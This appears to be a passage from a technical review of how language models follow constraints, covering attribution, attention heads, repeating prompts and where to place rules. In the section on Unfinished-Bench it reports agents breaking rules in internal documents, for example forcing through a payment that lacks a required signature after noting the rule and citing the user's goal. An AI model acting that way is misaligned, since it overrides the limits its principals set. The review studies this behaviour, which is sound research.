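This kind of measure, called attribution, covers everything between the input and the output, including all heads and layers, the feed-forward parts, and indirect routes through other tokens, whereas an attention weight belongs to a single head. In the paper, the model's "attention" to a constraint refers to this importance score.

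In the mixed order, constraints had similar importance at every position, including the middle. In the two sorted orders, importance rose and fell in steps along the list. Importance was highest in the hard-first order, both in total and for every type except content and start-or-end constraints. Those were also the two types that the model followed less often in that order.

The paper calls this a strong correlation but gives no correlation coefficient. Its evidence is that a constraint's importance and its compliance rate change in the same direction for eight types of constraint. Moving a constraint could change both without one causing the other.

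There is also a circularity, because the importance score describes the answer the model actually wrote. Suppose the constraint is "reply in French" and the model starts with "Bonjour". That word might have a probability of 0.90 with the constraint and 0.01 without the word "French", which gives an importance of 0.89 before rescaling. If the model ignores the constraint and starts with "Hello", the word "French" may have lowered the probability of "Hello" from 0.98 to 0.60, for an importance of −0.38. Breaking the constraint therefore makes it seem to have had little influence. Scoring the same fixed answer in all three orders would avoid this problem.

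Averaging over the answer can hide influence too. *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026) removes one constraint at a time and records the effect on each answer token. In one example, a constraint that required a postscript had its strongest effect about 257 tokens into the answer, on the tokens "Post" (−6.65) and "script" (+8.96). An average over hundreds of tokens would make this constraint look unimportant, because it would dilute these two scores and their opposite signs would largely cancel.

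### What an attention weight leaves out

Attention weights are a worse guide to influence than attribution. One reason is that published attention curves usually average over many heads. Vicuna-7B, the model in most of the calibration experiments, has 1,024 heads. If ten of them carried the support assistant's price rule and their attention to it fell from 20 to 2 percent, the average over all heads would fall by less than 0.2 percentage points. An equally small rise in the other heads would cancel that drop in the average.

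A high attention weight also doesn't guarantee that a token contributes much. If a rule's span included the attention sink at the start of the input, the rule would look better attended than it is.

Each token contributes its attention weight multiplied by its value vector to an update. A token with a weight of 0.60 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06. One with a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 4 contributes a vector of length 0.20, over three times as long with a twelfth of the weight. V-Steer relies on this when it increases obedience to a system prompt by scaling values instead of weights.

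Finally, later tokens may already carry a rule's information, so the model can use the rule in its answer without attending to the rule's own words. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) traced these indirect routes in OLMo models with 1 billion parameters and found that a token after the instruction was crucial to producing the right output. In one two-sentence instruction, the model seemed to rely on a representation that was already complete at the first full stop. If rule eight works this way, attention on the words "never quote a price" could be close to zero in a reply that follows the rule.

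### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about a similar question before large chat models existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained recurrent networks with a single attention layer to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the words with the most attention should also be the most important by other measures, and changing the attention should change the prediction.

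"Attention is not Explanation" ranked the words of each text by attention and by importance, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. Depending on the dataset, the average correlation was between 0.08 and 0.47 when importance was measured by gradients, and between 0.05 and 0.44 when it was measured by leaving words out. With gradients, the correlation was much higher, at 0.48 to 0.84, in a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention layer. This fits the idea that attention is less informative about a word's importance once the word's representation includes information from other words.

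The second test changed only the attention weights in the trained network. In one negative film review, the model originally attended strongly to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found a very different set of weights that gave the same prediction, and randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, find the correlation results convincing but reject the second test. A network learns its attention together with its other parameters, so replacing the weights by hand, separately for each text, doesn't show that a trained model would ever use the new ones. They also argue that a prediction can have several valid explanations, so finding another set of weights doesn't make the original explanation wrong.

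Attention barely mattered on some of the datasets. On one set of news articles, giving all words equal attention lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960. For the other datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple model that processed each word in isolation, using fixed attention weights from different sources. Some of these weights, called adversarial, came from networks trained to make similar predictions with different attention.

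| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On three of the four datasets, the original weights were clearly more useful than the adversarial ones, so they contain information about which words matter.

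The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Learned attention is not arbitrary, but it ranks importance poorly, so it is not enough to support the second claim in the chain. Neither paper tested transformers, whose many layers of attention give a token many more indirect routes to affect the output. A low weight in one place is therefore probably even weaker evidence about a token's influence.

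### Do particular heads carry constraints?

If only a few heads matter, it makes sense to find them and ignore the average. The best-known example is the retrieval head, which copies information from earlier in the text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified these heads by hiding a sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asking a question about it. (This is not the Wu team that proved the results about causal masks.) A head copies a token if its highest attention weight falls on a token of the needle and the model is writing that same token at that moment. Each head's score is

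$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{\text{needle tokens that the head copied}}{\text{all tokens in the needle}}$$

An attention head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Each head's final score is its average over about 600 tests, which used texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and placed the needle at ten depths. Only 3 to 6 percent of heads scored above 0.1, and 45 to 73 percent scored zero. Chat training hardly changed which heads scored above 0.1.

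Wu and colleagues disabled retrieval heads to test whether models need them. With the top 50 disabled, about 5 percent of the total, every model scored below 50 percent on the needle test, while disabling random heads did far less harm. On questions about news articles, disabling retrieval heads lowered the F1 score by up to 23.1 percent. It also badly damaged step-by-step reasoning, which requires a model to refer back to the question, but hardly affected answers given without reasoning. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes training a model to prefer its own answers to those of a copy with its retrieval heads disabled, and reports that this improved the model's use of long inputs.

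This is good causal evidence about copying facts. Some constraints also require copying, such as including a keyword or ending with a given phrase. But a constraint like "Never quote a price" gives the model nothing to copy, so retrieval heads may play little part in following it.

Whether a model follows a constraint may depend on other heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared two kinds of head in 12 models and found that learning a task from a few examples depends mainly on heads that encode the task, and less on heads that copy. Following written instructions seems to depend on yet another set. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) identified the 20 most important heads for instructions and the 20 most important for examples, and found that the two sets shared only four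 to seven heads. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) suppressed the heads that support instruction following separately from those that support learning from examples.

However, instructions seem to depend on more attention heads than examples do, with a smaller effect from each, so there may be no small set of "constraint heads" to monitor. These experiments also concern instructions that define a task, such as naming something about an animal. A prohibition that applies throughout a long reply may work differently.

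It is unknown whether any such heads are less active for constraints in the middle. Wu and colleagues placed their needle at ten depths, but their retrieval score averages over them. In their error analysis, when a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, the attention sink. If the relevant heads did the same when rule eight was halfway through the manual but not when it was at the top, that would directly support the first claim in the chain.

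### Attention in failures and successes

The evidence is mixed on whether constraints get less attention when a model breaks them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, asked models to reason step by step before answering, which lowered Llama-3-8B's compliance on IFEval from 75.2 to 59.0 percent. They then measured Qwen2.5-1.5B's attention to the constraints, averaged over all heads and layers, as it wrote its final answers. Attention was usually lower after reasoning, and fell most when reasoning had reduced compliance.

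That is consistent with the chain, but it doesn't show which causes which. A model that breaks a constraint by adding an unwanted explanation may attend to the constraint less because it is writing that explanation. Reasoning also adds text that takes up attention, so attention to the constraint automatically falls somewhat. But compliance had no meaningful relationship with the length of the reasoning, which counts against simple dilution of attention as the cause of the failures.

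*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) defines a score that corrects for the length of the text and treats each head separately. It takes the smallest set of tokens that together receive half of a head's attention and compares the constraint's share of that set with its share of the whole text:

$$\text{constraint attention} = \frac{\text{constraint's share of the high-attention tokens}}{\text{constraint's share of all tokens}}$$

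Suppose half of a head's attention falls on 100 of the 6,000 tokens in the shop's prompt, and those 100 include two of the five tokens in rule eight. The rule then makes up 2 percent of the high-attention tokens but 0.083 percent of the prompt, and dividing the first figure by the second gives a score of 24. A score of 1 would mean that the rule's share of the high-attention tokens was no larger than expected by chance.

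The clearest evidence against the chain comes from Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to complete 2,500 short prompts with one word, such as "The capital of France is", while obeying an instruction not to use the obvious word. Rana compared failures and successes among the 903 prompts where the model had at least an 80 percent chance of giving the forbidden word without the instruction:

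| Measured under the instruction | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention on the forbidden word in the instruction | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Attention on "Do not" | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Fall in the forbidden word's probability | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| Push towards the word from the last feed-forward part (logits) | +12.4 | +9.7 |
| Push from attention in the last layer (logits) | −0.8 | −1.2 |

The average attention weight on the instruction was almost the same whether or not the model followed it. Successes and failures differed in the last six of the 28 layers, where the feed-forward parts pushed harder towards the forbidden word in failures. Attention pushed against the word in both groups, but less in failures. Its contribution can differ at the same average weight when the value vectors differ or when a few heads behave differently.

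Rana also replaced the model's internal state at the point of answering with its state from a run without the instruction. When the model had avoided the forbidden word, replacing the last layer's state raised that word's probability by 0.38. Replacing only one layer's attention output never changed the probability by more than 0.10. So the instruction's effect was present in the late layers but not concentrated in any single layer's attention.

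These prompts were short and the constraint's position never varied, so the experiment cannot rule out an attention problem in the middle of a long prompt. It also averages the attention weights over heads. Some of the gap in suppression follows from defining a failure as an answer that contains the forbidden word. But the experiment shows that a model can break an instruction that gets as much attention as usual.

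### What would establish the cause?

The gains from steering don't settle the question. They show that more attention can improve compliance, which would be possible even if attention was normal when the model broke the rule. An invented example makes the difference clear. Suppose the model follows the price rule whenever the rule's push against naming a price exceeds the pull towards naming one, and the push is half a unit per percentage point of attention:

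| Case | Attention | Push | Pull | Result | After doubling attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule at the top, ordinary question | 4% | 2 | 1.5 | Followed | Followed |
| Rule in the middle, less attention | 2% | 1 | 1.5 | Broken | Followed (2 against 1.5) |
| Rule in the middle, customer insists on a price | 4% | 2 | 3 | Broken | Followed (4 against 3) |

Doubling the attention fixes both failures, but low attention caused only the one in the second row. Raising attention to 4 percent, the level the rule has at the top of the prompt, would fix that failure but not the one in the third row.

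The right test therefore restores attention on the rule only to its usual level. It would start with prompts in which the model follows the same rule less often in the middle than at the top. For each head, the researcher would record the attention on the rule at the top and impose that amount when the rule is in the middle. The researcher should also make the reverse change. If low attention causes the failures, reducing attention on the rule at the top to its mid-prompt level should produce similar failures.

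Suppose compliance with a rule is 90 percent when it is at the top of the prompt and 70 percent when it is in the middle, and restoring attention to the rule in the middle raises compliance to 84 percent, closing 14 points of the 20-point gap. A control should apply the same change to an unrelated span, because Kang and Kim found that boosting random prompt tokens also improved scores a little. If the control raised compliance to 74 percent, only 10 of the 20 points could be attributed to attention on the rule itself.

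The intervention would also have to cover the tokens between the rule and the answer, since they may relay the rule's content. The harder requirement is finding a reliable drop in compliance that low attention could explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such drop for rules in the middle of the 250-line file.

### Other explanations

A rule in the middle of a long prompt may fail for reasons unrelated to its place. Each makes a different prediction:

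| Possible cause | When should compliance with rule eight improve? |
|---|---|
| Low attention in the middle | When attention on the rule returns to its level at the top |
| Overload | When the shop deletes other rules, even if attention on rule eight stays the same |
| Delay | When the price comes up early in the reply |
| Conflict with habits | When the model is less inclined to mention a price |

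Overload is the explanation with the most consistent support, because compliance falls as rules are added in nearly every experiment that varies the number of rules. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* also found that, in part of the range, compliance varied erratically from one list length to the next, and attributes this to interactions between particular constraints. Overload could still work partly through attention, since more rules have to share the same total attention. Deleting the other rules while holding attention on one rule fixed would separate the effect of overload from that of attention.

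Delay is consistent with the decline within long answers, both in Kutomanov's substitutions and in the study of configuration files. Mittal also uses it to explain why closing phrases fail. Similarly, the postscript constraint mattered most at only two tokens, which came hundreds of tokens into the answer.

The evidence that models ignore constraints because they conflict with the model's habits is strongest for forbidden words. In Rana's experiment, the model violated the constraint 5 percent of the time when it was unlikely to use the word anyway, and 44 percent of the time when it was very likely to. Naming the forbidden word made it more probable in 27 percent of failures and 13 percent of successes. Raising attention to such an instruction might even increase violations if the extra attention falls on the word itself.

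Habits from training can also affect how well a model follows length constraints. *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (2025) reports that removing signals to "be helpful and comprehensive" improved compliance by 598 percent on average, and concludes that training for helpfulness was the main cause of failure. An improvement that large means compliance started very low in at least some cases. Removing those signals doesn't undo the training, so the failures may have come more from conflicting instructions than from training.

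The assistant's inclination to break a rule is easier for the shop to measure than its attention to the rule. The shop can delete rule eight, ask the same questions, and count how often the assistant quotes a price. If the assistant breaks the rule mostly on questions where it nearly always quoted a price with the rule deleted, the shop should suspect that the rule conflicts with the assistant's habits before blaming the rule's position in the middle of the prompt.

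## Does repeating a constraint help?

Restating constraints at the end of a long conversation can help a lot. In the clearest test, it raised compliance by more than 20 points for each of three models from 2024. The reason is less clear, because the restated constraints were also closer to the answer and collected in one list. Repeating a whole prompt improves answers to many kinds of question, but the main experiments did not measure compliance with constraints.

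The shop could repeat rule eight, "never quote a price", by sending the whole prompt twice, restating the rule after the customer's question, or stating it in two places in the system prompt, such as the list of rules and the manual's page on prices. Sending the prompt twice still leaves the last copy of the rule 5,640 tokens from the answer, while restating the rule after the question puts the last copy right next to the answer.

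### Repeating the whole prompt

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) sent prompts twice in a row to seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and asked for answers without reasoning. Repetition significantly raised accuracy in 47 of 70 model-test combinations and never significantly lowered it. At the lenient threshold used (p < 0.1), chance alone would produce only three or four significant gains and about as many losses.

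The proposed explanation is the causal mask, which stops the tokens of rule eight from attending to the manual and the customer's question, since both come later in the prompt. In the second copy, every token can attend to the entire first copy. The second "never quote a price" can therefore attend to the customer's question, and the second copy of the manual can attend to the rule.

Two results fit this explanation. In multiple-choice tests, repetition helped more when the options came before the question. In that order, a model given a single copy processes the options before it has seen the question. Padding the prompt with full stops to the length of the repeated version did not help, so the extra length was not the cause.

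None of the seven benchmarks scores compliance with a constraint. Three are multiple-choice tests, two are sets of maths problems, and two are lookups in lists. The prompts do contain constraints, such as replying with one letter in a fixed format, but the results show only whether the answer was right. In one lookup, the model must give the 25th of 50 names, and repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21 to 97 percent. That name is in the middle of a list, but finding it is a counting task. Leviathan and colleagues also designed both lookups to show where repetition is useful.

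The benefit of repetition mostly disappears when models reason first. Leviathan and colleagues found that repetition produced five gains, one loss and 22 ties when models thought step by step. They expected this, because reasoning often starts by restating parts of the prompt. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with an average gain of 3.1 points when the prompt asked for a direct answer and 0.7 points with default prompts.

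Results on small models are also less consistent. Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They also tested one of them, Qwen2.5-3B, on RULER and other benchmarks:

| Test | Model | Prompt once | Prompt twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-3B | 66.9% | 68.5% |
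| MMLU | Qwen2.5-3B | 62.5% | 60.3% |
| MMLU | Llama-3.2-3B | 54.1% | 54.8% |
| MMLU | Gemma 4 E4B | 74.0% | 72.9% |
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | Qwen2.5-3B | 77.7% | 79.2% |
| RULER, 8,000 tokens | Qwen2.5-3B | 80.0% | 82.3% |
| RULER, 16,000 tokens | Qwen2.5-3B | 72.3% | 72.3% |

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so Qwen's loss of 2.2 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The RULER tests used only 1,300 questions, so the gains at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens could be due to chance.

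Repeating only part of a prompt may be enough. Widjaja and colleagues repeated only the 15 percent of tokens they expected to be hardest for the model to predict, and Qwen's average rose to 68.3 percent, nearly as much as with full repetition. Repeating random tokens helped much less. But their method introduces the repeated tokens with "Pay attention to these key tokens", which adds emphasis as well as repetition. It also selects words that are hard to predict, and a short, ordinary rule such as "never quote a price" may contain few of them.

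### Restating constraints at the end

The best evidence on constraints comes from Epstein, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *MMMT-IF*. They used 71 conversations of up to 20 turns about a few images. Between questions, the user added up to six constraints, such as "Start every sentence with the letter (S)", which applied to the rest of the conversation. A program checked every answer. In a second version, Epstein and colleagues left the constraints in place and also listed all of them at the end of the input:

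| Model | Original places only | Also listed at the end | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.3% | 73.9% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 85.6% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.1% | 97.4% | 89% |

The paper gives the average gain as 22.3 points, although the figures in its table average 22.6. Answers also became more consistent. The models answered each question four times, and the share of questions where all four answers met every constraint rose from 16 to 43 percent.

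Epstein and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty was retrieving the constraints from the conversation, not following them. Claude's results fit that conclusion, because with the final list it did slightly better than the human writers who had the constraints listed in front of them (94 percent). Gemini's results fit it less well, because Gemini still broke about a quarter of the constraints when they came right before its answer.

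However, the final list changed several things at once. It repeated each constraint, put the copy close to the answer, and gathered constraints that had been scattered over many turns. It also made clear that the constraints still applied, which was not always clear from their original wording. These results support restating constraints in a long conversation, but they do not show which of these changes helped. They are also weaker evidence that restating would help with the shop's prompt, where the rules are already in one list and plainly apply to every reply.

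### A reminder that did not restate the constraint

In Mittal's experiment on second tasks, a new prompt format raised compliance by 13 to 21 points when the second task was to summarise a news article. The format ends by telling the model to follow "ALL of my formatting instructions above", without saying what they are. Kutomanov describes the format as repeating the instruction at the end, but it only refers back to it, so the result is weaker evidence for repetition than this description suggests.

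The format also put the constraint at the top under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION" and dropped the writing task that came with it in the original prompt. With the news article, answers averaged 324 tokens instead of 629.

Dropping the writing task probably matters a lot. With two tasks, a model may put a required ending after the first one, as it did with the song that ended in "Peace!", whereas a single task leaves only one place for the ending. In all 18 combinations of model and task, compliance was higher under the new format than under the original prompt without the second task. The format therefore did more than undo the effect of the second task, and some of the gain probably came from the model's job being easier.

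Mittal tested the closing reminder by itself in a separate experiment with one to five constraints and up to three maths problems. With the reminder, the share of answers that met every constraint was 5.8 points higher for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. With about 120 prompts per version, the standard error of such a difference is up to five points, so the true effect could be zero. In one condition, DeepSeek's rate fell from 70 to 40 percent with the reminder, but that is a difference of three answers out of ten.

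The gain of 13 to 21 points is evidence for the whole format, but it doesn't show whether repeating the constraint helps, because none of the prompts repeated it.

### Can extra copies do harm?

Repetition sometimes makes no difference. Leviathan and colleagues cite an experiment by Shaier (2024) in which repeating only the question did not help. Stating the question twice also made little difference in Liu and colleagues' document test.

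In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) repeated a single noun up to 30 times and measured how likely 13 open models were to produce it next. In the three models tested directly after the repeated block, more copies made the noun more likely until the effect levelled off. When the block was followed by the opening of a new sentence, such as "The word I keep thinking about is", the noun's probability usually peaked and then fell as copies were added. For Qwen2.5-14B, it was 0.22 with three copies and 0.07 with thirty.

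Wang reports that word probability drops in every model, but the main statistic would almost always show a drop. It compares each word's probability at 30 copies with its highest probability at any number of copies, including 30, so it can never show a rise. SmolLM2-1.7B, for example, has an average drop of 14 percent even though its average curve was still rising at 30 copies. The average curves of the other 12 models did turn down, which is better evidence of a drop.

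We can learn little about instructions from these results, because the prompts contained none. The measure was how readily a model produced a word, which would be a failure if the word were forbidden. In 11 of the 13 models, the average probability was highest with three or more copies, so the results give little reason to worry about stating a rule twice. Wang limits the claim to predicting single tokens.

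The experiment is more relevant to whether attention measures influence. As the number of copies rose from 3 to 30, the share of Qwen2.5-1.5B's attention on the repeated block rose from about 11 to 47 percent, while the noun's probability peaked and then fell by half. More attention on a text did not make its content more likely to appear in the output.

Some failures may also persist however often the constraint is repeated. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) measures how often a model breaks at least one constraint in its final proposal but restates its constraints correctly when asked. If the assistant can recite rule eight, which forbids quoting prices, and still quotes one, a reminder may not address the cause.

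### Recency, a second copy or emphasis?

A rule restated at the end may work better because it is close to the answer, because there are two copies, or because repetition signals that the rule is important. Each explanation needs its own control:

| Explanation | Version of the prompt that tests it |
|---|---|
| Recency | One copy of the rule, at the end |
| Second copy | Two copies side by side in the original list |
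| Emphasis | One copy in the original place, marked "IMPORTANT" |
| Still in force | One copy in the original place, and "All earlier rules still apply" at the end |
| Extra text | One copy in the original place, and an unrelated rule of the same length at the end |

Placing two copies of the rule side by side barely changes its distance from the answer, and the second copy still cannot attend to the manual or the customer's question, which come later. Sending the whole prompt twice lets the second copy of the rule attend to both without bringing it closer to the answer. If compliance improves only when the whole prompt is repeated, the causal-mask explanation becomes more plausible.

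The shop could also shuffle the rules in the second copy. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) used a similar control with images. A second copy of the image with its patches shuffled helped as much as an ordered one, so the gain came from processing the whole image again. Shuffling the rules would show whether the second list helps rule eight in any position or only when it is last.

Recency and the second copy are the easiest to separate. In this invented example, the shop measures how often the assistant avoids quoting a price:

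| | No copy at the end | Copy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No copy in the list | 40% | 82% |
| Copy in the list | 70% | 85% |

Restating the rule raises compliance from 70 to 85 percent. Moving it to the end instead raises compliance to 82 percent, so the second copy adds only three points. Epstein and colleagues tested the two versions in the bottom row but not a version with the constraints only at the end. Two other experiments, one of them in *The Compliance Gap*, also test a repeated instruction, and the next section compares it with their other placements.

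### What does repetition cost?

The cost depends mainly on how much text the shop repeats. The last column assumes that it stores the model's computation for the unchanging start of the prompt and reuses it for every customer, which many providers allow:

| Version | Total tokens | Attention computation | New tokens to process per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 6,000 | 1 | 100 |
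| Rule eight restated after the question | 6,005 | 1.002 | 105 |
| All fifteen rules restated after the question | 6,300 | 1.10 | 400 |
| Whole prompt sent twice | 12,000 | 4 | 6,100 |

Doubling the prompt's length quadruples the attention computation, because twice as many tokens each attend to twice as much text on average. The rest of the network's computation only doubles. For the short prompts in Widjaja and colleagues' main test, total computation also doubled. The model also has to keep twice as many keys and values in memory while it writes its answer.

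Storing the start of the prompt makes the difference much larger. The second copy comes after the customer's question and depends on it, so the model must reprocess it for every customer. At 1,000 questions a day, sending the whole prompt twice adds 6.1 million new tokens, compared with 105,000 for restating rule eight. The shop could avoid this by repeating only the system prompt before the question, but then the second copy could not attend to the question.

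In Leviathan and colleagues' tests, repetition did not make answers longer, and response times increased only for the Claude models on very long requests. The tests ran in early 2025 through the providers' own services, where network delays may have hidden small differences in response time.

Restating a rule can also have side effects. A reminder placed after the customer's question may end up in the user message, where the model may give it less authority than the system prompt. The shop also has to keep both copies the same. If it later allows prices from the catalogue but changes only the list, the reminder at the end will still forbid them.

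## Does moving a constraint help, and where should it go?

Moving a constraint can help a lot, but the best place differs between models. The largest differences came from taking a rule out of a tool description or an internal document. None of the four placement experiments in this section moved a rule out of the middle of a long prompt. They mostly show the effect of the slot a rule is in, such as a tool description, and of the text around it.

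### System prompt or user message

Eliav (2026, *Prompt Design at Scale*) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for writing a short essay. The same list appeared either in the system prompt or at the start of the user message. Five rules covered the essay's form, such as its length and closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule. The essay task followed the list in both versions, so moving the list changed which message held the rules but kept each rule's rank in the list and depth in the prompt almost the same.

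The table shows how compliance with 160 rules changed when the list moved from the system prompt to the user message:

| Model | Change in compliance |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.6 points |
| Qwen 35B | +5.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No clear difference |
| Qwen 27B | −1.8 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −8.7 points |

These are per-constraint rates, because no answer met all 160 rules in either place.

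The 1.8-point gap for Qwen 27B may well be due to chance. Each model gave 80 answers per placement, which makes 12,800 rule checks for each model and placement. The gap is clear only if those checks are independent, but an answer that stops early can fail dozens of rules at once. At 70 percent compliance, a correlation of 0.05 between checks on the same answer would raise the standard error of the difference from about 0.6 to 1.7 points. The three larger differences would still be clear after a correction of that size.

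Gemini's loss may have a separate cause. When it was given 40 or more rules in prose or in a table, the visible answer often contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model's internal check of the rules. If such answers were more common when the list was in the user message, they would account for part of the 8.7 points. The published figures don't show whether they were, because Eliav pools the text formats when comparing the two places.

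The number of rules mattered far more than the slot. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94 percent of answers when given 10 rules, in 24 percent when given 40, and in none when given 80. The differences between slots were measured on lists of 160 rules, so they are weak evidence about a support assistant with 15.

### Tool descriptions and documents

*The Compliance Gap* tested whether an agent would follow an instruction to open files one at a time when it also had a tool for reading them in a batch. The experiment placed the instruction in the system prompt, the user message or a tool description, or repeated it, and measured compliance from the log of tool calls. Across 192 sessions, compliance ranged from 26 percent when the instruction was in the tool description to 65 percent when it was repeated.

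The paper also compares the tool description's 26 percent with a figure of 55 percent. If 55 percent is the average of the other three placements, the system prompt and the user message averaged about 50 percent, and repeating the constraint added about 15 points. With roughly 48 sessions per placement, a 15-point gain could be due to chance, but the tool description's deficit is too large for chance to explain.

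The paper's claim that content explains four times as much variance as position needs some care because the two figures, 35.8 and 8.9 percent, come from different experiments. The content experiment compared wordings that ranged from "check these files" to "do NOT batch read", a much larger change than moving a sentence. Content would probably have explained very little if the wordings had been close paraphrases. Position can also matter a lot in practice even if it explains only 8.9 percent of the variance, since it was associated with a range of 39 points here.

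Another experiment in the same paper suggests an alternative to moving a rule. Removing the batch tool raised compliance from 0 to 75 percent. Similarly, the shop could take the prices out of its manual, leaving the assistant with fewer prices to quote.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, compared a rule in an internal document with the same rule in the user's request. In each of their 97 scenarios, set in fictional organisations, an agent can fully complete the task only by breaking the rule. For example, a finance procedure requires two signatures for a payment, and the payment tool shows that one is missing. The agent can stop and report the problem or force the payment through.

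The table shows how often 12 open models broke the rule. "Persistence" means that the prompt told the agent to keep going until the task was done, and that the software sent it back to work up to six times when it stopped.

| | Rule in a document | Rule in the user's request |
|---|---|---|
| Without persistence | 32.2% | 4.7% |
| With persistence | 43.6% | 8.5% |

All 12 models broke rules more often when the rules were in documents than when they were in requests. Without persistence, the gap was 45 to 64 percentage points for six of the models and 0.5 to 5.2 points for the other six. Gemma 4 31B broke 66 percent of rules in documents and 1.5 percent of the same rules in requests.

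The models had usually read the rules they broke. With persistence, 98.3 percent of document-rule violations came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. A judge model reviewed 98 of these violations and found that the agent had written the rule down before acting in 87. In most of the 98, the agent gave the user's goal as its reason. Distance doesn't explain the gap either, because the agent reads the document after the request, which puts the document rule closer to the action.

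The most likely explanation is that models give more authority to a user's words than to a document, but two other differences between the versions may contribute. The user's request named the items the rule covered, whereas in the document version the agent had to work them out from its tools. And when a session grew long, the software summarised the earlier conversation but kept the first message in full, which protected the rule only when the user had stated it.

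This is a good reason for the shop not to leave "never quote a price" on the manual's page about prices. The experiment did not test the system prompt, so we can't tell from it whether the rule would work better there or in the user message.

### Moving a rule within a document

In *Measuring What a Specification Determines*, Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych (2026) had two models translate database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, guided by a long specification. They varied the position of a rule on how to write text parameters, keeping its wording identical. They put it in a closing paragraph of the document on data types, in a row of that document's main decision table, or in both places, or they left it out.

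Only one of the two models responded to the change. The other complied 3 to 6 percent of the time wherever the rule stood. The paper lists the responsive model's four rates without labels, and the last column matches them to the averages:

| Place of the rule | Both models | Responsive model |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 19% | 38% |
| Closing paragraph | 23% | 47% |
| Both places | 34% | 64% |
| Row of the decision table | 42% | 78% |

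Putting the rule in the closing paragraph was barely better than leaving it out. Putting it in the table row probably worked better because the model uses that table when choosing a data type. If so, the benefit came from placing the rule next to the decision it governs.

The data from Grynets and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that the second, weaker copy competes with the first. When they reran the same test on a similar number of code units, their comparisons between versions had a median spread of 14.4 points. They treat effects of 8 to 15 points as exploratory, and the loss from duplication was 8 points. The 19-point gain from the table row is above that range, but it comes from one model.

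Another comparison in the same paper had the opposite result. When a revision of the specification merged a rule into the table, compliance fell from 57 to 50 percent for one model and from 20 to 3 percent for the other. This comparison is less controlled because the two versions of the specification may differ in other ways.

Repetition worked better than any single position in one experiment but worse than the best single position in the other. These results are compatible because a rule already in a good position may have less to gain from a second copy. In the specification, the rule in the table row was badly placed, and repeating it in the closing paragraph raised compliance from 23 to 34 percent. Restating constraints at the end of a long conversation also had a large benefit, which fits this explanation because those constraints had been scattered over many earlier turns.

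An earlier test by Grynets and colleagues compared labelled, ordered blocks with the same content in a flat arrangement. The stronger model's results differed by less than one point. But deleting the block of constraints didn't change its results either, so this test could not have shown an effect of placement.

### Telling the model where to look

Instead of moving a passage, a developer can tell the model where it is. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2024; not the Zhang team behind PASTA), in *Can We Instruct LLMs to Compensate for Position Bias?*, call this an attention instruction. Its first sentence tells the model which part of the search results contains the answer, and its second tells the model to use that part as its main reference. They tested it on six open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and on GPT-4o-mini, using Liu and colleagues' document questions with three or nine documents.

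Pointing the models to "document 2" helped, as long as the documents were numbered, but pointing them to "the midsection part" of the results did not. For Llama-2-7b-chat, naming the right document raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points. The models seem to have matched labels rather than judged positions, because "midsection" began to work once the middle documents were labeled with it.

In Mistral-7B, the instruction also increased attention to the named document, so prompt wording can do part of what attention steering does, even in closed models.

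The method can seriously reduce performance when the instruction names the wrong document. Llama-2-7b-chat lost up to 25 points in this case. Some of that loss is unsurprising, because the instruction falsely stated that the document contained the answer. But a developer usually doesn't know which document contains the answer, so the method is of limited use for document search.

With constraints, the developer does know which rule needs attention. The shop could number its rules and write "Rule 8 applies to every reply" after the customer's question. Nobody appears to have tested this. The main risk is that emphasizing rule 8 would weaken compliance with the other fourteen. A pointer makes more sense for a long rule than for a short one, since restating "never quote a price" takes about as many words as pointing to it.

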